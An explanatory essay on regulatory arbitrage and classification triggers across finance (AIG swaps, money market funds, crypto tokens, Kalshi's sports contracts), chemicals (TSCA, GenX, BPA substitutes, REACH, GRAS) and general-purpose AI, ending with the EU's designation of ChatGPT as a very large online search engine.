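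In a clearer case of gaming, European banks bought swaps from AIG to reduce the capital they had to hold, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank normally needed capital worth 8% of its corporate loans, or €80 million on €1 billion of loans. If another bank guaranteed the loans, the rules counted only a fifth of their value, so the requirement fell to €16 million. AIG sold the swaps through a French bank it owned, so they qualified as bank guarantees. AIG reported $379 billion of these swaps in its 2007 annual report, but they caused almost none of its losses. The damage came from the mortgage swaps, which AIG could sell without holding reserves because of federal and New York State decisions.

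People still disagree about how much those decisions mattered. Peter Wallison, a Republican member of the crisis commission, dissented from its report and said it had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* describes a second large source of loss, a program that lent out securities for cash. Most of the securities belonged to AIG's life insurers, which the states did regulate, and AIG had put much of the cash into mortgage investments. The lending program lost about as much as the swaps did. Specialist bond insurers also sold protection on mortgage securities, and several collapsed despite state supervision and capital rules. Classifying the swaps as insurance would probably have made AIG's swap business smaller, but might not have made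 it safe.

In September 2008, New York announced that it would regulate covered swaps from January 2009. Mondaq's *New York Insurance Department Announces Change in Regulation of Credit Default Swaps* noted that the plan depended on whether the buyer had a "material interest" in the bond, a phrase the department hadn't yet explained. The state shelved the plan in November 2008 because federal rules seemed likely. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over swaps and barred states from treating them as insurance. The act also added powers to counter evasion and to designate large firms for supervision.

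### Deposits under another name

Money market funds began in the 1970s as a way around a federal cap on the interest banks could pay on savings, a rule that few people now defend. The cap was a little over 5% for much of the decade, while market rates went far higher. A money market fund pools its customers' cash, lends it for short periods to governments and companies, and passes on the interest. Customers can usually withdraw at a dollar a share and often write cheques, so many treat the fund like a bank account.

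People who put money in a money market fund legally own shares in an investment fund, which the SEC regulates. The fund doesn't have to hold the capital a bank must, and it pays nothing for deposit insurance. The SEC also deliberately let these funds keep their share price at exactly one dollar, although the value of their investments moves slightly every day.

The arrangement worked until September 16, 2008, when the Reserve Primary Fund, which held $785 million of Lehman Brothers' debt, cut its share price to 97 cents. Investors pulled about $300 billion out of similar funds within days, and the Treasury had to guarantee the industry. Like an uninsured bank, the funds were vulnerable because all their investors could ask for cash at once. Bair (2010), who then ran the federal deposit insurer, said that differences between the rules for banks and for the "shadow banking system" had led to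 "rampant regulatory arbitrage." The SEC tightened its rules in 2010 and 2014. The Federal Reserve still had to support the funds again in March 2020, and the SEC tightened the rules further in 2023. The funds still aren't banks, and by late 2025 they held more than $7 trillion.

Savers did gain from the original escape from interest caps. Banks lost so many deposits that Congress phased out the caps during the 1980s. This fits Fleischer's view that some regulatory arbitrage is better than none, though the structure that avoided a bad rule on interest also avoided useful rules on capital.

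### When is a token a security?

The American test for whether a crypto token is a security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about an orange grove. The W. J. Howey Company sold strips of the Florida grove, and most buyers hired its sister company to tend the trees, pool the fruit and share out the profits. The Court held that this was an investment contract, which counts as a security. Under the Howey test, a security exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The test is a function trigger because it looks at the substance of the deal, so a seller can't avoid it by changing the label.

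Some companies have tried to avoid financial regulation by describing their product as something other than an investment. In 2017 a start-up called Munchee sold tokens to fund a restaurant-review app and described them as "utility" tokens that buyers would one day spend in the app. The SEC stopped the sale because Munchee had also told buyers that the tokens would rise in value as the company improved the app.

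Other cases are harder because a token's legal status can change even if its code doesn't. A team that sells tokens to pay for a network it has yet to build looks like Howey's company. But if the network later runs without the team, someone who buys the same token from another holder isn't clearly relying on anyone's efforts. In July 2023, a New York judge ruled that Ripple had sold its XRP token as a security to institutions but not to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Later that month, another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a different case.

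Whether a crypto token is a security or a commodity determines which rules apply to its issuer and to the exchanges that trade it. An issuer of securities must register them or find an exemption, and a platform that trades them needs the SEC's approval. If the token is a commodity, the CFTC can pursue fraud but has no general power to license or inspect the exchanges where people buy it outright. Such an exchange can therefore handle billions of dollars without a federal market regulator. When FTX failed in 2022, its CFTC-licensed derivatives exchange stayed solvent, while customers of its main business were missing billions. But FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, so a new American rule might not have reached it.

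In the GENIUS Act of July 2025, Congress established that a dollar-linked stablecoin from a licensed issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, and required the issuer to hold reserves. For other tokens, the agencies have acted before Congress. In March 2026 the SEC issued an interpretation, which the CFTC joined, that most crypto tokens are not securities, although a sale of one can still be an investment contract. That month the two agencies also agreed to clarify product definitions together, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule*.

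The Clarity Act was meant to put the boundary between securities and commodities into statute. The House passed a version in July 2025 that would have given the CFTC authority over trading in "digital commodities." The bill would have set rules for the whole crypto sector for the first time, as Nam (2026) explained in *This bill could reshape crypto in America*. It failed in the Senate on September 15, 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported opposition from Democrats and a handful of Republicans. The boundary therefore rests mostly on how the agencies read *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, and later commissioners could revise that reading.

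### Is a bet on a football game a derivative?

The dispute over sports contracts stems partly from Dodd-Frank, the reform law passed after the AIG bailout. The law defines "swap" broadly, including any payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." A bond default clearly qualifies, and Kalshi, a CFTC-licensed exchange, says the result of a football game does too.

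On Kalshi, a customer might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses. Another customer takes the opposite side for 40 cents. Kalshi earns a fee, whereas a bookmaker profits when its customers lose. In January 2025 Kalshi began offering sports contracts nationwide, including in states such as Texas and California that don't allow sports betting. CFTC rules made this easy by letting an exchange certify for itself that a new contract is lawful and list it without waiting for approval. Sports now reportedly account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

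Congress seems to have foreseen part of this. Dodd-Frank lets the CFTC ban event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal acts if they are against the public interest. In the 2010 debate, Senator Blanche Lincoln gave Super Bowl contracts as an example of what this power was meant to prevent. In 2024, while suing for the right to list election contracts, Kalshi told a court that Congress hadn't wanted sports betting on derivatives exchanges, which is hard to reconcile with its current position. Still, some businesses, such as a bar near a stadium, gain or lose money depending on a game, and a customer may get a better price on an exchange than from a bookmaker.

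If the contracts are swaps, Kalshi argues, federal law displaces state gambling law, along with its licences, taxes and age limits. The appeals courts disagree:

| Court | Date in 2026 | States involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | April | New Jersey | For Kalshi |
| Ninth Circuit | August | Nevada | For the state |
| Sixth Circuit | September 25 | Ohio and Tennessee | For the states |
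| Fourth Circuit | November | Maryland | For the state |

*Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the first ruling. *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates* (CBS News, 2026) describes the second, which held that trading the contracts was gambling. *US appeals court rules against Kalshi, says states can regulate prediction markets* (Stempel, 2026) covers the Sixth Circuit's ruling. The Maryland decision is a weaker precedent than a count of the rulings suggests, because it upheld the refusal of an injunction and two of the judges agreed for different reasons (*Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*, Tupikova, 2026).

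New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, with support from 39 states and the District of Columbia, according to *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026). In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. By November 9 three petitions were pending before the Supreme Court, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026).

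In 2024 the CFTC proposed to prohibit sports contracts and wrote that it "is not a gaming regulator." It withdrew the proposal in 2026 under a new chairman, who called it a "frolic into merit regulation" (CFTC, 2026). But if every wager on a game is a swap, every sportsbook in the country is breaking federal law, because the public may trade swaps only on a CFTC-registered exchange. To address this, the agency excluded bets at state-licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap in October 2026 and proposed to add event contracts to it, so whether a wager is a derivative or a bet would depend on who sold it (Tupikova, 2026).

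According to InGame, CME Group, a large futures exchange that also takes part in prediction markets, told the CFTC that exchanges had listed thousands of contracts without adequate legal analysis and that some might not be swaps. On December 4 the CFTC approved a final rule on "public interest determinations" for contracts that involve the activities on Congress's list, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The Supreme Court or Congress will probably have to settle whether the states keep their power over gambling, because an agency rule can't.

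### Why regulators leave gaps, and why firms choose between them

Two agencies with neighbouring remits can each have a sensible reason to leave a product alone. Acting costs money and risks defeat in court, and the other agency might do it instead. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that supervising a product costs an agency c, that an unsupervised disaster costs each agency b in blame, and that b is larger than c. An agency is indifferent between acting and waiting when c equals b times the chance that the other does nothing. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each therefore stays out with probability c/b, and the chance that nobody acts is

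(c/b)²

If c is 4 and b is 10, that chance is 16%. If the agencies can blame each other, so that b falls to 5 for each, the chance rises to 64%. The model leaves out agencies' desire to gain jurisdiction, and the CFTC was hardly reluctant to act when it sued Utah.

Firms have their own preferences about who regulates them. A federal licence appeals to Kalshi largely because it can replace dozens of state ones. Many crypto companies would rather answer to the CFTC, which had a budget of $365 million in 2024, than to the SEC, which had about $2.1 billion. An agency may also be reluctant to upset a firm that provides much of its funding. The OTS was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and the largest payer, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue before failing in 2008.

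There are still serious arguments for letting firms choose who regulates them. Former Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan argued that a bank's freedom to change regulators protects it from an arbitrary or rigid one. The law professor Roberta Romano went further in *Empowering Investors* (1998), proposing that companies choose which state's or country's securities law governs them. She argued that investors would pay less for shares with weak protection, which would give companies a reason to pick good rules. This works only if the people who bear the risk can see it and charge for it. Shareholders might be able to do so, but taxpayers could not charge for the risk of AIG's swaps because they had no say in the price.

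Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so their ratings of the same banks can be compared directly. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues did this in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. They also found that banks failed at higher rates in states whose own examiners were more lenient.

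## How have chemicals avoided testing and restriction?

Chemical companies have less freedom than banks to choose a regulator, because a chemical's use usually determines which law applies. Bisphenol A (BPA), for example, is a building block of hard plastics and resins. When an American manufacturer uses it in the lining of a food can, the FDA regulates it. When a paper mill uses it in till receipts, where it helps the print appear, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates it under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). TSCA covers industrial chemicals, and its exemptions, according to the EPA, include drugs, cosmetics, foods, food additives and pesticides. A shopper can be exposed to BPA from both the can and the receipt, but no single agency is responsible for the total exposure.

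Within each law, regulators mostly sort chemicals by molecular identity (whether a substance is on a list) or by volume (tonnes a year). Identity is easy to verify, but an unlisted molecule isn't covered even if it behaves like a listed one. Volume is only a rough guide to exposure. Two tonnes of a perfume ingredient will touch far more skin than 2,000 tonnes of a solvent in a sealed reactor.

### The 62,000 chemicals that were there first

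When Congress passed TSCA, it told the EPA to compile an inventory of chemicals already on sale, which came to some 62,000 substances, according to Denison's *Primer on Lautenberg Act*. These "existing" chemicals could stay on the market without new testing. Any chemical not on the inventory was "new," and a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it.

The EPA could order tests on an existing chemical only after showing that it might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial, which is hard to do without tests. GAO reported in 2005 that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals and had restricted only five. One of the five was asbestos, but a federal appeals court threw out most of that ban in 1991 because the EPA hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The agency never tried another comprehensive ban under the original law. Companies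 introducing new chemicals had to hand over any safety data they had but didn't have to produce any, and GAO found that only about 15% of their notices included health or safety tests.

Congress chose this exemption for practical reasons. Laboratories could not have tested 62,000 substances at once, and years of use without obvious harm are some evidence that a substance is safe. But long use is much better evidence against poisoning than against cancer or infertility, which may appear decades later and have many other possible causes.

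Since Congress rewrote the law in 2016, the EPA has had to reach a decision on a new chemical before its maker can start production. It can order tests without first showing a risk, and it must judge whether a chemical is too risky without weighing the cost of restricting it. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, a fact sheet from the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, says the reform introduced the first enforceable deadlines for the EPA's work on chemicals and dedicated funding from industry fees, but that the work will probably remain slow.

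The EPA must have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way at any time, and each takes about three years. About 40,000 chemicals on the inventory are in active use, so at the minimum rate the agency would need 6,000 years to evaluate them all. Most don't need a full evaluation, but even if only one in a hundred did, the work would take 60 years. The second chemical the EPA restricted under the new process was methylene chloride, a paint stripper that has killed workers, and the agency didn't ban most of its uses until 2024.

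### One molecule, made on purpose and by accident

In 2008 DuPont notified the EPA that it wanted to make two new chemicals at its Fayetteville Works plant, on the Cape Fear River in North Carolina. Both are forms of a compound it called GenX. DuPont had developed GenX to replace PFOA, which was used to make nonstick coatings and had turned up in the blood of most Americans. GenX and PFOA are both PFAS, a large family of fluorine-based chemicals that break down extremely slowly.

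The EPA decided that it had too little information to judge the new chemicals and that they might present an unreasonable risk. In January 2009 the agency and DuPont signed a consent order that allowed production as long as the company captured or recycled 99% of the chemicals from its wastewater and air emissions (EPA Office of Inspector General, *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination*, 2020).

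But the plant was already producing GenX unintentionally. *Summary of Revised Proposed Consent Order and Response to Public Comment* (2019), from North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality, states that GenX also forms as a by-product in a separate part of the site that makes other fluorine chemicals. WRAL, a local broadcaster, reported that these releases went back to at least 1980. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, notes that the 2009 order doesn't apply to by-products from making other substances. This follows a general rule in American chemical law, which doesn't require notice of a by-product that has no separate commercial purpose. The 99% duty therefore depended on why the plant had made a molecule, although the molecule would reach a downstream town's drinking water either way.

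In June 2017, local newspapers and broadcasters reported GenX in the river. Treated water from the Cape Fear utility contained up to 1,100 nanograms per litre that month, nearly eight times the health goal of 140 that North Carolina set soon afterwards. The state then stopped the company from discharging process wastewater, and the state's DEQ found that GenX levels in the utility's water fell by well over 98%.

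Poor enforcement played a part too. The EPA first inspected the plant for compliance with TSCA on June 28, 2017, more than eight years after it signed the order, and its regional inspectors hadn't known that the order existed. The notice of violations it sent the plant's owner in 2019 listed no breach of the order at Fayetteville. The EPA was still investigating, but one would expect that result if much of the pollution lay outside the order.

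DuPont probably wasn't gaming the by-product rule. It had been releasing the by-product for almost thirty years before the order, so it can't have designed the process to avoid the order. The accusations against Chemours, the DuPont spin-off that took over the plant in 2015, are about secrecy. In its lawsuit, the State of North Carolina (2017) alleged that the company had failed to disclose the GenX in its wastewater and had misled the state about it. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, points out that the company's 2016 application to renew its discharge permit didn't mention GenX as a by-product. In WUNC's *GenX Challenge Regulating Emerging Compounds*, a county official recalls asking a Chemours representative whether it was all right to keep discharging the compound, and being told, "Yes, Mr. White, it's unregulated."

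The state and Chemours settled in 2019, so no court ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the company hid a discharge from the water regulator, which is a different offence from moving a product out of its class. The settlement also used a better criterion for which chemicals to control. It required the company to destroy 99.99% of all PFAS in the air emissions sent to its new incinerator, whether or not the plant made them on purpose.

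### BPA-free

BPA can imitate oestrogen, and governments began restricting it in 2008. Canada and then the EU banned it from baby bottles, and in 2012 the FDA withdrew its approval for bottles and toddlers' cups because manufacturers had already stopped using it. Scientists still disagree about how much harm it does at ordinary doses. The FDA has said that BPA is safe at the levels found in food, but in 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000.

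Many companies replaced BPA with bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF). All three molecules consist of two phenol rings (six-carbon rings with a hydroxyl group attached) and differ only in the bridge that joins them. The bridge is a carbon atom with two methyl groups in BPA, a sulphur atom with two oxygens in BPS, and a carbon atom with two hydrogens in BPF. This similarity makes BPS and BPF good substitutes in a factory, but it is also a reason to worry, because natural oestrogen has a phenol ring that helps it fit its receptor.

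Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden tested that worry in a 2015 systematic review, *Bisphenol S and F*. They followed a US National Toxicology Program protocol, which sets out in advance how to find and select studies. They found 32 studies, 25 using only cells or other laboratory systems and seven using live animals. In studies that tested a substitute alongside BPA, BPF was on average about as oestrogenic as BPA and BPS about a third as oestrogenic, although the results varied widely between tests. The substitutes also interfered with male hormones, and some animals had altered organ weights.

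Most of this evidence comes from cell studies, so it doesn't show that BPS makes people ill. But a parent who pays extra for a "BPA-free" bottle presumably wants less hormonal activity, and may be getting a similar amount from a chemical that scientists have studied much less.

Restricting chemicals by name encourages this kind of replacement even when nobody is trying to cheat. A manufacturer that has to give up one chemical looks for another that works in the same machines at a similar price, and the best candidates are usually close relatives. Toxicologists have often studied these relatives less because the original was more widely used, so the relatives are not on the list. If a regulator needs five years to assess each member of a family of ten, and manufacturers switch to the next one after each restriction, the family can stay in use for fifty years.

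The switch from BPA to BPS looks like ordinary substitution. Appleton Papers, a large American maker of receipt paper, replaced BPA with BPS in 2006, when there was no rule against BPA to evade. The case is a little less clear in Europe, where a strict limit on BPA in receipt paper took effect in January 2020. The European Chemicals Agency found that sales of BPS-based paper roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019. The companies that switched were responding to the law, but they were also complying with it by giving up BPA. The sellers of 6-methylnicotine went further by advertising a near-copy of nicotine as exempt.

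Regulators could restrict the whole family, but the usual objection is that some of its members are harmless. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency assessed 148 bisphenols and related chemicals and concluded that more than 30 needed restriction because of their possible effects on hormones or reproduction. A ban on all 148 would have included more than a hundred chemicals with no specific case against them, though a ban on BPA alone would have missed about thirty that had one. Makers of fluorine chemicals raise the same objection to regulating PFAS, a much larger family, as a group. The objection is serious because a company that loses a harmless chemical may replace it with a worse one from outside the family. Still, the agency had too little information on many of the remaining bisphenols to call them safe.

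In December 2024, the EU adopted a compromise for food packaging, banning BPA and any other bisphenol it has formally classified as a cause of cancer or a serious hazard to hormones, genes or fertility, a group that already includes BPS. This leaves harmless bisphenols legal, but the ban doesn't cover a new bisphenol until someone has tested it and the EU has classified it.

### Below a tonne, and too big to count

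European law otherwise puts much more of the burden on companies. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company may not make or import a substance in quantity until it has registered it and supplied safety data. Unlike TSCA, REACH applied this duty to chemicals already on sale, with the last deadline in 2018. How much data a company owes depends mainly on its own yearly volume:

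| Tonnes a year, per company | Main health data required |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | None, because there is no duty to register |
| 1 to 10 | Short tests, such as skin irritation and mutations in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | Also a 28-day toxicity study and a screening test for effects on reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | Also a 90-day study and a study of effects on unborn offspring |
| 1,000 or more | Also further reproductive studies and sometimes a cancer study |

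Each band includes the requirements of the bands above it in the table, with some exceptions. In the lowest band, many older chemicals need only data on physical properties if nothing suggests that they are hazardous.

The bands exist because the longer studies can cost hundreds of thousands of euros and use many animals, which is hard to justify for a chemical made in small amounts. But a substance that disrupts hormones at tiny doses may never be tested for effects on reproduction if a company makes less than ten tonnes of it a year. The limits also apply to each company separately. If ten importers each bring in 900 kilograms of a chemical, nine tonnes enter the EU and none of them has to register it. The importers may simply be small, but a corporate group could avoid registration deliberately by dividing its imports among subsidiaries. The United States has a volume rule too, under which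 the EPA gives a new chemical a shorter review if its maker produces no more than ten tonnes a year.

REACH also exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, from registration. It does so because most are too large to pass through cell membranes and there are too many to register individually. Companies must normally register the monomers, the small molecules that link to form the chain. But polymers that are hazardous themselves or break down into something hazardous still go unregistered. In 2020 the European Commission promised to extend registration to "polymers of concern."

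Intermediates, which a factory makes only to turn into other chemicals, face fewer requirements if the company keeps them strictly contained. This does the public no harm if the chemical never escapes. But the company itself judges whether its containment is good enough, and the European Chemicals Agency has found companies claiming the reduced requirements in registrations for uses that didn't seem to qualify. Some may have been trying to save money on tests and others may have made honest mistakes, but a registration file rarely shows which.

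### Ingredients that companies declare safe

American food law goes further and lets a company decide that its own ingredient needs no approval. Since 1958 a new food additive has needed the FDA's permission, but the law excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Congress had in mind ingredients such as vinegar and baking powder, which it made little sense to review. But a company can also conclude that a new substance is GRAS and start selling it without telling anyone.

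This is self-classification, and it conflicts with the legal test, which requires experts to "generally recognise" that an ingredient is safe. They can hardly do that if they have never heard of it. The experts are not independent either. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 GRAS notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Notification was voluntary, so the sample left out companies that chose not to notify the agency. The researchers reported in 2013 that in every case the safety judgement came from an employee of the manufacturer, a consultant it had hired, or a panel picked by the manufacturer or consultant.

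The FDA doesn't know how many food ingredients companies have introduced without notifying it. Henderson (2026), in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*, reports that the agency had filed more than 1,200 notices by March 2025, and that it relies on a 2011 estimate of about 1,000 more substances that companies had cleared themselves. The agency has tended to learn of problems after the fact. In 2022, for example, nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish that contained tara flour, a protein-rich powder. The FDA concluded two years later that the flour wasn't generally recognized as safe (GRAS).

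Most companies that use the exemption are doing what the law allows, so it would be wrong to call the whole practice gaming. In the worst cases, a company sends in a notice, learns that the FDA has doubts, asks the agency to stop its review before ruling, and sells the ingredient anyway. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, described ingredients that turned up in food after their makers had withdrawn notices in this way.

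On August 11, 2026, the FDA proposed to make the notices mandatory. Under the terms summarized in the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a company would have to send the FDA its reasons for considering an ingredient safe, and a notice it later withdrew wouldn't count. For self-declared ingredients already on sale, it could instead file a short form that names the substance and its uses, without safety evidence. Like the TSCA inventory, these forms would give the regulator a list of what is on the market but little information about its safety.

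The proposal doesn't require approval, because the FDA accepts that it has no power to demand it, and a company could keep selling an ingredient during the review. The FDA also doesn't say that food would be illegal if a company sent no notice, only that it would consider the omission when choosing which ingredients to examine. But it may never learn about an ingredient that a company doesn't report, and so couldn't examine it. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, objected to the lack of clear enforcement and urged New York's governor to sign a state bill that would force companies to disclose their safety evidence.

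Comments on the proposal close on December 9, 2026. The duty to notify would begin about twenty months after a final rule, so it can't apply before August 2028. It may take longer, since the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory expects a significant legal challenge (*Self-GRAS No More*). The FDA would need more authority to stop companies from deciding for themselves whether their ingredients are safe, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has asked Congress to grant it.

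## Why is a general-purpose AI system hard to classify?

The maker of a general-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant, often can't predict what its customers will use it for, whereas a company that declares its own food ingredient safe at least knows that people will eat it.

A general-purpose AI system is hard to classify because people use the same product in many ways, and each use can suggest a different regulatory regime. Suppose a man who runs a small firm pays for an AI assistant and shares it with his fifteen-year-old daughter. In one day, he asks it what a rash and a fever might mean, which pension fund to choose, how to rank forty CVs, and who is standing in the local election. His daughter, who is lonely, then talks to it until midnight.

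| Use | Regime it suggests | What the trigger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting symptoms | Medical devices | A maker that intends its product for diagnosis or treatment |
| Suggesting a pension fund | Investment advice | A business that recommends a particular investment to a particular client |
| Ranking job applicants | The EU's rules for high-risk AI, and discrimination law | For the AI rules, a system intended for recruitment; for discrimination law, an employer's decision |
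| Naming election candidates | Search engines | A service that searches the web and, for the EU's strictest duties, has at least 45 million monthly users there |
| Comforting a teenager | Companion-chatbot laws, where they exist | Usually a product able to keep up a social relationship |

Discrimination law works best here, because it applies to the man's hiring decision whether he ranked the CVs with software or by hand. Most of the other regimes apply only if the product or its maker meets certain conditions, and those conditions may not be met. For example, a maker that never offered the assistant for diagnosis can argue that it doesn't sell a medical device, even if the assistant gives the man the same answer a medical device would have.

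### Four difficulties

A general-purpose AI system is hard to classify, first, because its maker names no single purpose for it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that policymakers spent a decade designing AI rules around systems built for one task. A typical example is a program trained on past hiring decisions to rank CVs. Its developer can hold back some of the records, compare the program's predictions with the known outcomes and calculate how often it is right. Another tester can repeat the test, and a regulator can check whether the program treats men and women differently.

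A general-purpose language model learns mainly by predicting missing words in text, so there is no single task to test it on. Developers instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but those scores are weak evidence of how well the assistant will rank forty CVs in response to one man's instructions. The features that general-purpose systems share are mostly technical, such as their size or the computing power used to train them. Wang and colleagues write that rules based on those features tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." They would rather regulate uses and consequences, and accept technical triggers only as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe and stems from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

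There is a good argument for regulating the model as well. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, arises when a developer trains the model. Every product built on the model inherits that capability, and a regulator looking at any one application may not notice it. The two papers disagree less than they first seem to, because help with weapons could meet all the conditions for a last resort. Poor pension advice probably wouldn't, since financial regulators already have rules about advice.

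Secondly, users decide how to use the system after the sale. The man turned a general assistant into a recruitment tool by pasting in some CVs, so a regulator who checked products before launch would have had no recruitment tool to check. The law also tends not to hold makers responsible for uses they couldn't foresee. Wang and colleagues give the example of telephone makers, who aren't liable for crimes that people arrange by phone. But the comparison is too favourable to AI companies, because an assistant, unlike a telephone, composes the advice it gives. A company that runs an assistant online can also change the assistant's behaviour quickly and study how people use it, so it can hardly call medical use unforeseeable once millions of people ask about their symptoms.

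Responsibility is also divided. Suppose the man instead buys a hiring tool from a start-up that adapted a large developer's model by training it further on records of past hires. If the tool ranks older applicants too low, the cause could be the original model, the start-up's records or the way the man used the results. Under American product law, a supplier of parts is generally liable only if the part was defective or the supplier had a substantial role in building it into the final product. This rule works for a brake pad because an engineer can take it out of the car and test it. Further training alters the model itself, so a court can't simply separate the start-up's contribution from the original model.

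Wang and colleagues don't think this makes the law unworkable. A court can hold everyone in a supply chain liable and let them argue over who pays, and under the EU's AI Act, a business that changes a system's purpose can become the system's legal provider. But they expect lawsuits to become longer and more expensive, which matters a lot to a rejected applicant with little money.

Finally, a developer can give an AI assistant new abilities while people are using it, whereas a hip implant stays much the same once a surgeon has fitted it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, OpenAI's count of search users in the EU rose from 11.2 million that month to 41.3 million for the six months ending in March 2025. The count for the next six months was 120.4 million. That was well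 above the EU's size threshold for search engines, although many ChatGPT users had signed up for a chatbot and never installed anything new.

### When old rules meet new products

Many governments leave each use of an AI system to the regulator that already handles that use. Schwab and colleagues examined rules and guidance up to July 30, 2026, from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India and Japan but not the United States or China. About a quarter of the 101 documents they included cover a single sector, such as finance or health.

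This approach has a practical advantage, because a bank that receives guidance on AI from its financial supervisor expects questions about it at the next inspection, even if the guidance isn't law. But the supervisor has authority only over the firms it already supervises. If the man's bank offers him a chatbot that suggests pension funds, the bank has to answer for it, whereas the company behind a general assistant may not be on any financial register. Of the 97 relevant provisions in the sector documents, only four called for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four was enforceable.

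Old triggers cause a similar problem in incident reporting. Some countries send reports of AI incidents through channels built for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. Schwab and colleagues found that these channels usually keep their original triggers, so an incident with no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment may not require a report, however much harm it does. For example, the daughter could become seriously ill after months of bad advice from the assistant without any of those events happening.

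A regulator can change this without building a new regulatory system. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, and India's cybersecurity agency lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events firms must report within six hours. The study leaves out court decisions, so it wouldn't show cases where judges extended an old definition to cover AI.

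### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs companies that transmit, store or help people find online content. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Lawmakers finished the text in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

A chatbot inside a social network is easier to classify because the network already has a class, whereas ChatGPT, as a standalone service, needed its own. In October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the European Commission said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of a service it had already designated. It took this approach in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into X that included Grok, its built-in chatbot.

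On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that had previously contained only Google Search and Bing. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to enter the strictest tier.

The DSA defines a search engine by function, as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format." The phrase "in any format" helped the Commission classify ChatGPT as a search engine, because an answer written in paragraphs can count as well as a list of links. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief published reasoning that ChatGPT responds to users "including by searching the web" and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies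 as an online search engine."

In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had already argued that the definition should depend on what a service does for its users, not on how it works inside. The same month, *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) pointed to a passage in the AI Act's preamble that treats a chatbot as a way of providing a search engine when it searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and writes a single answer.

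The size threshold caused less trouble. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the methods behind them, but only a very large error would have put the true number below the threshold. The figure also left out people who used ChatGPT without search, since OpenAI had confirmed that its published counts cover only the use of search, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count as 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026.

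OpenAI now has to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, which include harm to minors, mental health and elections. It must also pay for independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

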